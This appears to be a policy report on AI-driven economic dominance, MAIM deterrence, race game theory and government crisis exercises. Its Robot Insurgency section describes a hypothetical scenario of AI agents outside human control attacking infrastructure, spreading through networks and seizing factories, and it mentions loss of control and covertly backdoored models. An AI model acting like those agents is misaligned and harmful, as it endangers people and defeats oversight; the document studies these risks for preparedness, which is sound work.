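Very fast growth is hard to achieve when construction takes a long time. Suppose a factory takes two years to build. For the economy to double every year, the stock of factories would have to quadruple in that time, which is conceivable if each factory can equip several new ones. For the economy to double every month, the stock would have to grow about 17-million-fold, so monthly doubling is possible only if construction becomes much faster.

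Long construction times could keep one country from outgrowing the rest of the world. RAND's later work on economic dominance uses figures of 2.5 to 6.5 years for a chip factory and 1.25 to 5.5 years for a data centre. Some of that time is spent waiting for permits and scarce equipment, and a determined government could shorten those waits. The Forethought interview suggests that a fast-growing economy would also want cheap, disposable infrastructure, since better designs would soon replace it.

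According to the same interview, scarcity of raw materials is not a hard barrier, because a richer economy with enough energy and machinery can mine poorer ores, recycle more and substitute one material for another. But an economy that doubles every year is 1,024 times as large after ten years, so these adjustments would have to keep happening on a scale that nobody has tried. Many of the best deposits are also in other countries, whose governments could charge a high price or refuse to sell.

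### Trade, suppliers and embargoes

Countries that trade freely grow as one economy, so the biggest trading bloc pulls ahead, rather than the biggest country. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output. If it tried to grow without trading, the countries producing the other three quarters could trade with each other and outgrow it.

Davidson concludes that a country or bloc needs more than half of world output before it can leave the others behind. He thinks the United States could reach that point through its lead in AI. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and Davidson estimates that a similar rise would take the American share to about 70 percent. The American share is already 25 percent, so it can't rise eightfold, but an eightfold rise in the ratio of the American economy to everyone else's, from 1:3 to 8:3, would bring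 the share to about 73 percent. The United States and its allies already produce more than half of the world's output.

But no country makes everything it needs. Advanced chips depend on specialised companies in several countries, such as ASML in the Netherlands, which makes the machines that print the finest circuits. If America were cut off from ASML, it would have to reproduce decades of engineering before it could make more of its best chips.

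Davidson accepts that a sudden break in trade could cut everyone's output to a third. If the leader started with more than half of the world's output, it would still have more than half afterwards and could then outgrow the rest. He thinks it more plausible that the leader would separate gradually, accepting slower growth while it replaced its foreign suppliers. If output were doubling every few months, lasting dominance would seem well worth the lost growth.

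The assumption that everyone would suffer equally is doubtful. The growth of a leader that relied on foreign chip machines could slow by much more than a factor of three, because chips run the AI workers that everything else depends on. The suppliers might also prefer to wait. If a rival was six months behind in AI, ASML could turn down the leader's offer and sell to the rival later on better terms.

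Other countries could also impose an embargo before the leader had built its own supply chain. Kokotajlo thinks a country with a long enough lead in an intelligence explosion could easily outgrow the world unless it faced a very strong embargo or a physical attack. He is not sure that even an embargo would work, because that depends on how much industry and raw material the leader needs to start a robot economy. The countries imposing the embargo would also have to keep to it, although each would be giving up the most useful technology in the world and could gain a lot by secretly selling to the leader.

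Davidson considers another reason for restraint. If 100 people have equal shares of the economy, 51 of them could form a bloc and outgrow the other 49. But 26 of the 51 might then do the same to the remaining 25, and people who foresee this might refuse to join the first bloc. Davidson thinks that a shared ideology could hold a bloc of countries together, and that a single country has a government to stop its regions from breaking away.

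### Whether rivals could copy the leader

The objection that troubles Davidson most is that other countries could copy the leader's technology. The leader has to discover each new technology, but followers can take apart a product, hire someone who worked on it, or learn from the announcement that it is possible. Japan and China grew much faster than the United States for long periods in the twentieth century by adopting technology that already existed. More recently, OpenAI's announcement of its o1 model included a graph showing that answers improved when the model had more computing power to think, and this announcement made it much easier for others to build similar models.

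The leader's own companies would also spread the technology. AI would supply abundant mental work, but most of the world's factories, machines and manual workers are outside the United States. An American AI company could earn far more by directing workers in German factories than by operating only in the United States. The first advanced robots might therefore appear in Germany, where they would build more robots. American companies might own some of these factories, but Germany could tax them, and German engineers could study them.

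To prevent this, the US government would have to stop its companies from making some of their most profitable sales. It would have to accept a smaller economy in return for a larger share of the world economy, and perhaps exclude friendly democracies too. That would be hard to defend to American voters. Davidson therefore thinks the leading country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only if it made a large and well-coordinated effort to prevent copying. He thinks the most likely version is a bloc of the United States and its allies that extends today's export controls on AI chips to outgrow authoritarian countries. A small group that had seized power in a coup might also try.

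In an exchange with Davidson, Kokotajlo disagreed about how hard it would be to stop copying. He argued that a leader could keep its best AI and industrial technology for itself and sell only its second-best, which would still be better than anyone else's. The leader would earn a lot of money without giving away what it needed to stay ahead. Suppose its technology were advancing at 100 times the normal speed, and a foreign company took six months to take apart a new product and copy it. By then the leader would have made 50 years' worth of progress at the normal speed, and the copy would be obsolete.

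Davidson replied that the foreign company would have AI too, and that AI should speed up copying about as much as inventing. Kokotajlo had been picturing human engineers competing against superintelligence. They therefore disagree mostly about whether other countries could get comparable AI in time, by building it or by buying it from one of several rival American companies.

Kokotajlo's strategy of withholding the best systems works only if the leader is several steps ahead. If it is one step ahead, its second-best system is roughly what its rivals already have, and they have no reason to buy it. A leader only a few months ahead would have to choose between selling its best technology and giving up the income. The strategy is therefore much more convincing after a fast intelligence explosion than before one.

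A single company could coordinate itself better than a country and would find it easier to refuse harmful sales, but it would start with very little capital. Davidson puts the world's productive physical capital at about $400 trillion. A company that somehow acquired $1 trillion of it would need nearly nine doublings to overtake everyone else. If it had nine months before rivals caught up in AI, its capital would have to double every month. At one doubling a year, it would take almost nine years. The government would also have to let a private company acquire more industry than the rest of the world combined. Davidson considers it unlikely but surprisingly plausible that a company could outgrow the world, and he became more open to the idea after deciding that the company's AI would by then be well beyond AGI.

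### RAND's decisive economic advantage

*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026) uses equations to model how self-reinforcing growth and copying affect the gaps between a leading bloc and a following bloc. It tracks gaps in the quality of their AI, how widely they use it, and how much hardware they have to run it. Better AI is worth using more widely. Wider use provides experience that improves the AI, and the extra income pays for more hardware. Meanwhile, copying and the follower's own investment shrink the gaps.

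The leader has a decisive economic advantage when the feedback is stronger than these forces, so that the gaps keep widening and no policy open to the follower can restore the balance in time. The term describes a difference in resources and doesn't imply that the leader can coerce anyone.

A lead can lock in even if technology spreads freely. Call the yearly rate at which wider use improves AI β, and the rate at which better AI widens use ρ. Without this feedback, the gap in quality would close at a rate a, and the gap in use at a rate b. If hardware is plentiful, the lead grows when

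βρ > ab

Suppose both gaps would close at 20 percent a year, so ab is 0.04. If β and ρ are both 0.1, their product is 0.01, which is below ab, and the lead fades. If both are 0.3, the product is 0.09, which is above ab, and even a tiny lead grows. Sytsma calls this loop a flywheel.

A hardware shortage slows AI-driven growth, but it can also protect the leader. The richer bloc can buy more chips and build more data centres, which lets it use more AI, learn more from it and earn more to spend on hardware. The follower can't afford to keep up. An intelligence explosion locks in a lead more directly, because the bloc with better AI can use it to improve its AI faster.

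The lead faded in only about a fifth of Sytsma's 4,000 simulations. In about half of them, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years. These shares are not probabilities, because Sytsma drew each uncertain number evenly from a wide range. The range for AI's effect on its own progress ran from −0.30 to 0.50, and a positive value amounts to assuming something like an intelligence explosion. Five eighths of that range is positive, so most runs included this assumption from the start. Among the runs that reached a hundredfold gap, 96 percent included it.

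The comparisons between runs are more informative. Extending the initial head start from 3 months to 24 hardly changed how often the lead faded, but it raised the share of runs with a hundredfold gap from 46 to 62 percent when investment responded quickly. In this model, the strength of the feedback determines whether a lead lasts, and the length of the head start mostly affects how large the lead becomes.

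Sytsma also took the runs that ended in a hundredfold gap and restricted the leader once it was five times as rich as the follower. The strongest package, which limited both the leader's AI progress and its hardware, prevented the hundredfold gap in 93 percent of cases without an intelligence explosion, but in only about 12 percent with one. Restricting the leader earlier helped more than restricting it more forcefully later.

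A government that wants to know which situation it is in should therefore watch how fast the gaps are changing, rather than wait for a milestone such as AGI. Sytsma proposes three indicators:

- how quickly each bloc is expanding its use of AI
- how much of its income it reinvests in hardware
- how much its AI improves as a result of being used.

Outsiders can estimate the first two from sales, construction and electricity use. The last is much harder to estimate because AI companies hold the evidence and have good reasons to keep it secret.

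The model doesn't explicitly include trade between the blocs, which is a serious omission because much of Davidson's argument depends on trade. Adding it could shrink the gap by giving the follower access to the leader's products, or widen the gap by giving the leader more income to reinvest. The model also assumes that AI can fully replace human labour and that its owners stay in control.

### Taking the resources of space

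Even a hundredfold economic lead could be temporary. If the leader's technology reached its limits and its growth stopped, other countries would eventually catch up. Davidson thinks the leader could avoid this by claiming resources that nobody owns yet, especially in space. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches Earth, so a country that controlled the rest would have an overwhelming economic advantage even if its rivals later matched its technology.

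It is less clear that space could make a country dominant in the first place. If countries claimed the solar system's resources in proportion to their economies, one with 60 percent of the world's output would get 60 percent of them. It would get nearly all of them only if arriving first let it keep others out, and Davidson leaves open whether arriving first would allow that.

Other countries might see that the leader was going to outgrow them and try to stop it while they still could. Davidson suggests that the leader might reassure them with a credible promise to respect their sovereignty. But the promise would have to remain credible after the leader had become too strong for anyone to enforce it. A government that doubted the promise would have to act before the leader's expansion into space was under way.

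## How fear of a rival's lead could bring on a crisis

Fear that a rival will gain a decisive advantage from AI could lead a government to start a war, even if the rival would never have gained it. Suppose Chinese leaders think there is a 30 percent chance that the United States will soon gain a decisive strategic advantage, and a 50 percent chance that it would then overthrow them. By waiting, they would accept a 15 percent risk of being overthrown. If they think that sabotaging American data centres would remove this risk but carry a 5 percent risk of nuclear war, some of them will want to do it. The numbers are invented, but the leaders' reasoning depends only on their beliefs, so it would be the same even if a decisive advantage were impossible.

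### The commitment problem

A state that expects to become dominant can't bind itself now to show restraint later, which is known as a commitment problem. China would have to give up its chance to act in return for an American promise to leave it alone, which nobody could enforce.

Better information about a rival doesn't necessarily prevent a crisis. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) cites work by the political scientist Robert Powell in which a shift in power leads to war even though both sides know each other's strength and aims. The paper also describes two ways AI makes this problem harder.

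The "power shift" problem is that a penalty large enough to restrain a government today may be too small to restrain it once it is dominant. For example, the United States might agree to forfeit $1 trillion if it attacked China. That is about 3 percent of its current yearly output, but it would be only 0.3 percent if AI made its economy ten times as large.

The other is the "type shift" problem: a government's intentions can change. A well-meaning president may lose the next election or become more aggressive as dominance comes within reach. If each president had an 80 percent chance of keeping the promise, the chance that three in a row would keep it would be about 51 percent.

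A promise of restraint also does not reduce the danger that the United States might lose control of its AI, so even Chinese leaders who fully trusted Washington's intentions could want to stop the project.

Fear of a rival's rise does not always lead to an attack. In the early 1960s the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme, as *Superintelligence Strategy* notes, but it did not attack before China tested its first bomb in 1964. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, give several reasons to doubt that a rival's AI programme would provoke an attack. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, cyberattacks might not be enough to stop the programme, and it is hard to imagine a government risking nuclear war over research that looks harmless.

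But they point out that the United States did risk nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis. They think preventive war would be most likely if an intelligence explosion were plainly under way. Taiwan adds to the danger. It makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, and China and the United States could already go to war over it. If the two countries were already fighting, an attack on a data centre would seem much less extreme.

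### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, proposed mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) in 2025 with Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They argued that states would sabotage a rival's bid for AI dominance, and that the threat of sabotage could deter anyone from making one.

MAIM takes its name from a play on mutual assured destruction, but it threatens to stop a project before it succeeds, while nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) compares MAIM to American efforts to prevent Iran from building a nuclear weapon. It adds that the risk of losing an expensive training run is a deterrent even if the victim doesn't know who caused the loss.

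*Superintelligence Strategy* makes two claims about MAIM. The first is the descriptive claim that AI powers are already in this situation, whether or not they have adopted it as a policy. Hendrycks and Khoja support this by pointing out how vulnerable AI projects are. The best models need billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres so large and hot that they are hard to put underground. Most AI companies have weak security, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years.

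The second claim is that states should make this form of deterrence stronger and more stable. They could tell each other which actions they would take and in what order, build data centres far from cities, and let rivals see what happens inside the centres. Hendrycks and Khoja hope these measures would prevent a dangerous race for some years, until governments can agree on limits that each can verify.

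The claim that sabotage is likely is separate from the claim that governments should threaten it. Sabotage might be likely but disastrous, in which case governments should try to prevent it. It might also be unlikely at present but worth threatening, because the alternative is an uncontrolled race.

### Delaney's estimate

Oscar Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* breaks the descriptive claim into three premises and estimates how likely each is to hold. For simplicity, Delaney assumes that the United States is ahead and China responds, though he thinks Russia may have even more reason to use sabotage because it can't compete in AI.

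| Premise | Delaney's estimate |
|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence | about 70% |
| If so, China attacks American AI development and delays it by at least six months | about 60% |
| If both hold, the United States backs down rather than risk a world war | about 60% |
| All three | about 25% |

Delaney expects China to follow American AI closely, but notes that many influential people there doubt that today's language models can lead to superintelligence. China may not notice a very fast intelligence explosion in time to act, while a very slow one may not create a decisive advantage for it to fear. He thinks an intelligence explosion lasting months to years would probably give China a reason to act and enough time to do so.

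China could launch cyberattacks, hire criminals to cut a data centre's cables, assassinate leading researchers, or fire conventional missiles. At the extreme, it could detonate nuclear weapons high above the United States, and the electromagnetic pulse would damage electronics across much of the country. Delaney considers the more severe options much less likely. China might also do nothing because it fears retaliation or expects to catch up by stealing American models.

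The third premise depends largely on American politics. Delaney thinks the public cares much more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominating the world, and that China would probably agree to limit its own AI as part of a deal. But American leaders might see backing down as weakness, or think China's warnings are a bluff.

In the most dangerous outcome, China does serious damage and the United States refuses to back down. The United States might then retaliate, or move its research into better-protected data centres and carry on. He does not calculate the probability of this outcome, but his estimates imply about 17 percent (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4). They also imply a 58 percent chance that China does no serious damage, with 30 points from China not expecting to lose its power and 28 from China expecting to lose it but failing to act effectively.

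The 25 percent figure could be too low, because deterrence can succeed without an attack. If the United States slowed down because it expected sabotage, MAIM would have worked even though the second premise, taken literally, was false. The figure could also be too high, because Delaney treats the premises as largely independent, though he acknowledges that China would be less likely to attack if it expected the United States to hit back hard.

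### The objections to MAIM

AI progress has no red line as clear as a nuclear strike. Delaney points out that the United States could add chips and enlarge its training runs a little at a time, so that no single step seemed to justify an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja propose a red line at an "intelligence recursion", in which a huge number of AIs develop the next generation without human help. They also argue that deterrence doesn't require exact limits. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and rivals seem reluctant to test how destructive it would have to be.

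A vague threat deters cyberattacks better than it deters AI research, though, because a national blackout caused by a cyberattack is impossible to miss. Companies can hide how much of their research is automated, and the amount increases gradually. A rival would have to decide how much automation was intolerable, and might have to rely on figures like Anthropic's, which come from the company's own models.

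David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI, objects that a recursion might take only days or weeks, leaving rivals no time to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections are for months to years. If it were faster, governments could agree on an earlier red line, provided they could check that others were respecting it.

Poor visibility could also lead a government to attack by mistake. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that an American company has secretly started a recursion. Suppose also that Chinese intelligence would detect a real one 90 percent of the time, but would report one 10 percent of the time when there was none. Half of its alarms would be false. If the chance of a secret recursion were only 1 percent, more than 90 percent of the alarms would be false.

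Hendrycks and Khoja answer that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM, and that inspections would improve visibility. That is true, but a government that has publicly threatened sabotage is under more pressure to act on an alarm than one that hasn't made such a threat.

Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND question whether the threat of sabotage would deter anyone. If the worst a country can suffer is losing its project, it does better to continue and risk sabotage, which might fail, than to halt and lose the project for certain. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that even a determined country would have to spend heavily on protection, leaving less for research, and might choose safer methods to avoid provoking its rivals. The threat of escalation beyond sabotage might make it stop altogether, but MAIM would then depend on that threat as well as on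 sabotage.

In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr, a RAND political scientist who worked on the critique with Rehman, considers this escalation the worst feature of the idea. He argues that neither country could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other without using nuclear weapons, so the threat isn't credible. Each side would also watch the other's research with growing paranoia, ready to start a war over ambiguous evidence.

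Hendrycks and Khoja say that critics blame MAIM for dangers that come from the race itself. They see a bid for total dominance as the real aggression and say that an agreed sequence of steps, starting with minor sabotage, would give both sides time to negotiate. This reply is convincing only if rivals would attack anyway. By Delaney's estimates, there is a 58 percent chance that China would not do serious damage. If it would not, encouraging both governments to plan attacks could create a new danger.

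A country could also protect its computing power by building data centres underground or by spreading training over many sites. Hendrycks and Khoja think this would be slow and expensive, and would confirm to rivals that the country was seeking dominance. Delaney adds that an attacker might secretly insert malicious code into a model, or just claim to have done so, and that either would make the military reluctant to rely on the model.

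For MAIM to work, AI projects have to remain vulnerable. Delaney notes that supporters of MAIM might therefore oppose the highest level of security for AI companies. But weak security would make the models easier to steal. Stealing them might calm a rival government, since it would no longer be so far behind, but criminals and terrorists could get the models too.

### Reassurance and resilience

Mazarr calls his alternative "Resilient Equilibrium". The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI development. Each would invest in intelligence about the other's progress, and the United States would keep up its own AI research to avoid falling far behind. The most important part is resilience: better cybersecurity, protected infrastructure, and data centres that are hidden, dispersed or defended. As with nuclear weapons, a country that could survive an attack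 and still retaliate would have less reason to panic.

Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps, reaching some fields long before others. Even a major discovery would take years to test and turn into products. If he is right, no country will gain complete control in a single moment, and governments should worry more about a series of separate dangers, such as AI-assisted terrorism. He accepts that leaders could still act rashly if they believed a sudden shift was coming, but says neither government seemed to believe this when he was writing.

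Mazarr's proposal is weakest in a fast intelligence explosion. Protecting American data centres would make the United States safer from attack, but it would also take away China's best way of stopping a project it feared. International relations scholars call this a security dilemma, in which one country's defensive measures make another feel less safe. The plan would therefore depend heavily on the promise of restraint, which is hardest to believe when AI is advancing that fast.

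Patell and Guest look for ways to make such a promise more credible. Some of these would give the United States more to lose by breaking it, which scholars call "tying hands". The simplest is to make the promise publicly, so that breaking it would damage the country's reputation. But if an aggressive American government hoped to gain more than it would lose, it could pretend to be restrained until it was ready to attack. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to China if the United States benefited, and other countries couldn't do much to punish a state that had become dominant.

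Other measures, which Patell and Guest call "foreclosure guarantees", would make domination difficult or impossible. In one that Delaney describes, developers could write into a model's basic rules that it must not help the United States overthrow a foreign government and must block attempts to build a model without the rule. He doubts that the US government would agree to restrict itself so much. China would also need a way to check that the rule was in the models the US military used, including secret ones.

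Patell and Guest accept that these measures would probably not be enough if China were certain that the United States would gain a decisive advantage and use it. But China is unlikely to be certain of either. In the example at the start of this section, waiting carried a 15 percent risk. If reassurance lowered the chance of an American attack from 50 to 20 percent, the risk would fall to 6 percent. If Chinese leaders also came to think that a decisive advantage was half as likely, it would fall to 3 percent, below the 5 percent risk of nuclear war from sabotage. The reassurance might not have to last forever, because China could expect to catch up eventually.

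### The race as a prisoner's dilemma

Fear of a rival's lead can also make a country develop AI faster and less carefully. The RAND paper *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models this as a game between two countries. Each chooses whether to develop AGI at a baseline pace or accelerate, which means putting less effort into safety.

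The country that gets AGI first receives a benefit A, and the other a smaller benefit B. If both choose the same pace, each has a 50 percent chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x. If either accelerates, both suffer a harm c, which represents dangers such as losing control of the AI or a conflict between great powers.

A country that accelerates alone raises its chance of being first from 0.5 to 1 − x. That is worth (0.5 − x)(A − B) to it. If

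(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

the gain is larger than the cost, and the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma: each does better by accelerating whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither did.

For example, let A be 10, B be 2 and x be 0.25, so the gain from accelerating alone is 2. The table compares costs of 1 and 3.

| What the countries choose | Payoffs if c is 1 | Payoffs if c is 3 |
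|---|---|---|
| Both stay at baseline | 6 each | 6 each |
| Only one accelerates | 7 for it, 3 for the other | 5 for it, 1 for the other |
| Both accelerate | 5 each | 3 each |

If c is 1, a country can improve its payoff from 6 to 7 by accelerating alone, so restraint breaks down. If c is 3, accelerating alone lowers its payoff from 6 to 5, so neither country has a reason to break an agreement to stay at baseline. But if one country expects the other to accelerate, it does better by accelerating too, because it gets 3 instead of 1. Game theorists call this a coordination game. Restraint is stable only if each country can trust or verify that the other is also holding back.

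In a longer version of the game, AGI may or may not arrive in each round, and the countries also earn something from ordinary AI progress while they wait. Let p be the chance that AGI does not arrive in a given round. If both countries choose a pace and stick to it, mutual restraint is stable when a round of restraint earns more than a round of accelerating alone, by at least

((1 − p)/p) × ((0.5 − x)(A − B) − c)

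With the numbers from the c = 1 column, the second bracket equals 1. If AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving in each round, the payoff from restraint has to be about 0.11 higher per round, and if the chance is 50 percent, it has to be 1 higher. In a prisoner's dilemma, restraint therefore becomes harder to maintain as AGI gets closer. Each country can also deter the other from accelerating by threatening to accelerate permanently in response, but both have to be able to detect cheating.

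### When restraint is in a country's own interest

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) gives a more hopeful account. In its model, each country either races or pauses to make its AI as safe as possible. A country scores 1 if it wins safely and 1 − W if its rival does, where W is the size of the winner's advantage. If the AI gets out of control, both score −C. Roussel and colleagues assume a 15 percent chance of catastrophe if the winner raced and none if the winner paused.

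That last assumption is the most important difference from RAND's model. Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries face the full danger as soon as either accelerates, so a country can't reduce it by holding back while its rival races. Roussel and colleagues assume that the danger depends on how careful the winner was. A country that pauses might still win, and then there is no catastrophe, so pausing can be the better choice even against a rival that is racing.

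The model's formulas show how bad a catastrophe must be to justify restraint. The figures below are for two evenly matched countries. The model also includes σ, a measure of technological uncertainty. The higher σ is, the less racing improves a country's chance of winning.

| Assumptions | Both can agree to pause if C is above | Each pauses even if the other races if C is above |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all (W = 1), low uncertainty (σ = 0.1) | 1.6 | 8.9 |
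| Winner takes all (W = 1), more uncertainty (σ = 0.2) | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Smaller advantage (W = 0.7), low uncertainty (σ = 0.1) | 0.8 | 5.9 |

In the first row, both countries race if C is below 1.6. Between 1.6 and 8.9, they are in a coordination game much like RAND's, and above 8.9, both pause without needing to trust each other. So in both models, a large enough shared cost ends the dilemma and favors joint restraint, but restraint is worthwhile without trust only under Roussel and colleagues' assumption about the winner's care.

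An uneven race is harder to stop because the country behind has more to gain by taking risks. If the leader would have an 80 percent chance of winning when both pause, the leader is willing to join a pause at almost any positive value of C, but the country behind joins only if C is above about 3.1.

The results depend on how much worse governments think catastrophe is than defeat. When W is 1, a country that loses safely scores 0, so a leader who thinks defeat is as bad as extinction has a C of 0 and will race. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning from *Superintelligence Strategy* about this attitude, which recalls the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red". Claims that AI will give the winner a decisive advantage also encourage racing, because they raise W in one model and A − B in the other.

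Roussel and colleagues think restraint is becoming more likely because fear of losing control is growing. They cite open letters, opinion polls and the founding of government AI safety institutes. But most of this evidence is from 2023 and 2024, and it measures concern about AI rather than how leaders would weigh catastrophe against defeat. Rendall and colleagues find little sign that the Trump administration cares whether superintelligence would be under human control.

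The word "pause" is also misleading, because in the formulas somebody still develops superintelligence and wins when both countries pause, with no risk of catastrophe. The model therefore supports slow and careful development more than a real ban. Neither model includes the option of sabotaging a rival, although a country that can't win a race might prefer to stop it.

### Three ways to lose a race

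Rendall and colleagues argue that the United States should avoid provoking a race to superintelligence. The United States could lose to China, the race could cause a war, or humanity could lose control of the AI. A race would make loss of control more likely because developing AI carelessly is faster than developing it carefully. Governments in a hurry would spend less on safety and find it harder to work together.

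Aschenbrenner, by contrast, thinks the United States should race to build a large lead, then use part of it to make its AI safe. Rendall and colleagues reply that this assumes China would not attack first and that an American government would be willing to give up part of its lead. The plan's aims also conflict, because a lead large enough to allow a long delay would frighten China, whose leaders would have no way of knowing that the United States meant to slow down.

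Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing to superintelligence now. They see neither the level of secrecy that surrounded the nuclear arms race nor public statements declaring that aim. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who attributes the story of a Chinese race almost entirely to people and organisations associated with the United States. The American government has not consistently acted as if it were in a race either, since it has allowed Nvidia to sell advanced H200 chips to China under certain conditions.

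The evidence is mixed. Roussel and colleagues mention that in 2025 Eddie Wu, the head of the Chinese company Alibaba, announced a plan to develop superintelligence, with more than $53 billion of investment. One company's ambitions don't show that the government shares them, but an American official looking for signs of a race could easily read them that way. Chinese officials can read President Trump's claim that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" the same way.

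Rendall and colleagues recommend joint research on AI safety, and think the United States should share what it learns even if China offers nothing in return. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, because a Soviet accident would have endangered Americans too. But safer AI could make governments more willing to race. If the chance of catastrophe in Roussel and colleagues' model falls from 15 to 2 percent, C must be above 3.5 instead of 1.6 for two evenly matched countries to be able to agree to pause. Sharing safety research would still make sense if the countries were going to race anyway, because the race would be much less likely to end in catastrophe.

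## What happens when governments face a crisis without prepared options

A government alarmed by an AI system, whether a rival's or one built in its own country, can use only the measures it already has. If nobody has prepared a moderate option, its leaders may have to choose between doing nothing and doing something extreme.

The United States had this problem with nuclear weapons in the 1950s, when it relied on the threat of all-out nuclear war. Henry Kissinger argued in 1957 that this threat was hard to believe because carrying it out could destroy everyone. As Ferguson (2026) recounts in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, the government then moved towards "flexible response", a range of smaller nuclear weapons that gave it options short of all-out war.

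Without middle options, a small change in officials' beliefs can move them from doing nothing to the most extreme response. In an example with invented numbers, officials think an AI may be spreading through the country's power stations. Ignoring a real intrusion would cost $100 billion. Disconnecting every station would prevent that loss but cost $15 billion, even if the alarm was false. If the chance of a real intrusion is 10 percent, ignoring the alarm has an expected cost of $10 billion, so the officials do nothing. At 20 percent, the expected cost is $20 billion, so they disconnect every station.

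If officials could also disconnect only the most exposed stations, doing so would cost $3 billion and limit the loss from a real intrusion to $20 billion. This would be the best choice if the chance of an intrusion were between about 4 and 60 percent. But officials can choose it only if they know which stations are most exposed, can reach the operators and have the legal power to give them orders. They are unlikely to arrange all of that in a few days.

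### The Day After AGI exercises

RAND runs two-hour exercises that put people in this position. In a typical run, 10 to 16 players act as the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that advises the president. A facilitator plays the National Security Advisor, and an expert briefs the players on a crisis set 12 to 18 months from now, in a world otherwise much like today's. The players discuss courses of action proposed by their imaginary staffs and recommend one to the president. In a second turn, the crisis changes, usually for the worse, and they advise the president again.

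Rich Girven of RAND counted 52 games, based on nine scenarios, in about a year. The players included policymakers, researchers, technologists and business leaders. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* now puts the total number of games in the hundreds.

### Two Moonshots

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes a scenario that RAND ran six times. Players first hear from American intelligence agencies that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on achieving AGI within 12 months. They then hear that a leading American company claims to have crossed the threshold to AGI and is asking for direct government support.

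Players had no good way to judge either claim. Many recommended measures that would speed up American AI whether or not the claims were true, such as more investment, looser energy regulation and company access to sensitive or classified data.

The players disagreed about how far to go. Those who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted an aggressive response that would have required the government to bypass its normal procedures. They were also more willing to consider measures that would help American AI but destabilise relations with China. Players who worried more about the dangers of AI itself were willing to give up part of the American lead in return for an understanding with China. The players had two hours to take a position on whether AGI would be decisive, a question specialists have debated for more than a decade.

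They wanted the government to be able to answer that question quickly. That would be hard, because even after eleven weeks at Anthropic with the company's cooperation, METR could give only a wide range for how much Anthropic's progress had sped up. A government without its own evaluators would have to rely largely on the company asking it for help.

### Robot Insurgency

The Robot Insurgency scenario begins with a cyberattack on American vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. The attack has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, similar attacks are happening worldwide, and nobody knows who is responsible. A week later, the players learn that AI agents outside anyone's control carried out the attack. The agents, whose goals are unknown, are spreading through computer networks around the world and have begun to take over factories.

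*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of the scenario over two months from spring 2025. The fourth was the only run in which every participant had government experience.

| Players | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current or former US government principals | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
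| Current or former US government staff | 1 | 0 | 1 | 8 | 10 |
| Senior analysts | 10 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 18 |
| Junior analysts | 2 | 4 | 9 | 0 | 15 |
| Total | 14 | 13 | 12 | 11 | 50 |

In every run, the players' advice depended on whom they blamed for the attack. If they blamed China, they considered it an act of war and wanted to mobilise to prevent a Chinese move elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If they blamed terrorists, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If they blamed a rogue AI, they wanted to work with China at once to lock down networks. The United States could hardly mobilise against China and ask for its close cooperation in the same week, so a wrong guess about the attacker in the first turn could have ruined the right response in the second.

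The players also became more aggressive when they did not know whether more attacks were coming, leaning towards preventive action even if it would be disruptive. They wanted to shut down the most dangerous machines but did not know which machines those were, who could switch them off, or whether the government could coordinate a shutdown. They also had no list of the infrastructure most at risk, so they used the Department of Homeland Security's list of critical sectors, which is far too general for deciding what to disconnect first.

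After learning that the attacker was an AI, players in all four runs wanted to strike back at it but did not know how. Their ideas ranged from isolating a single infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. They were also missing:

- a way to analyse an unfamiliar AI quickly and trace its owner
- communications that a rogue AI could not have compromised
- backups for essential services such as finance, food and health care
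- an established private channel to China for this kind of emergency
- ways to deter other states from exploiting the crisis.

Some players wanted to ask the public to destroy dangerous robots. Others feared that people would wreck machines the country needed to recover. Players discussed this in two runs and did not reach agreement in either.

The players identified some steps that made sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of military communications and isolating data centres that might be infected. A government that had decided on these steps in advance could take them while it was still working out whom to blame.

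### The European exercises

European officials ran into similar problems in a less extreme scenario. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest et al., 2026) describes three exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials acting as cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional AI model, for large-scale cyberattacks. The players' government had funded and promoted the model's developer, so acting against the company meant admitting a mistake and damaging a national asset.

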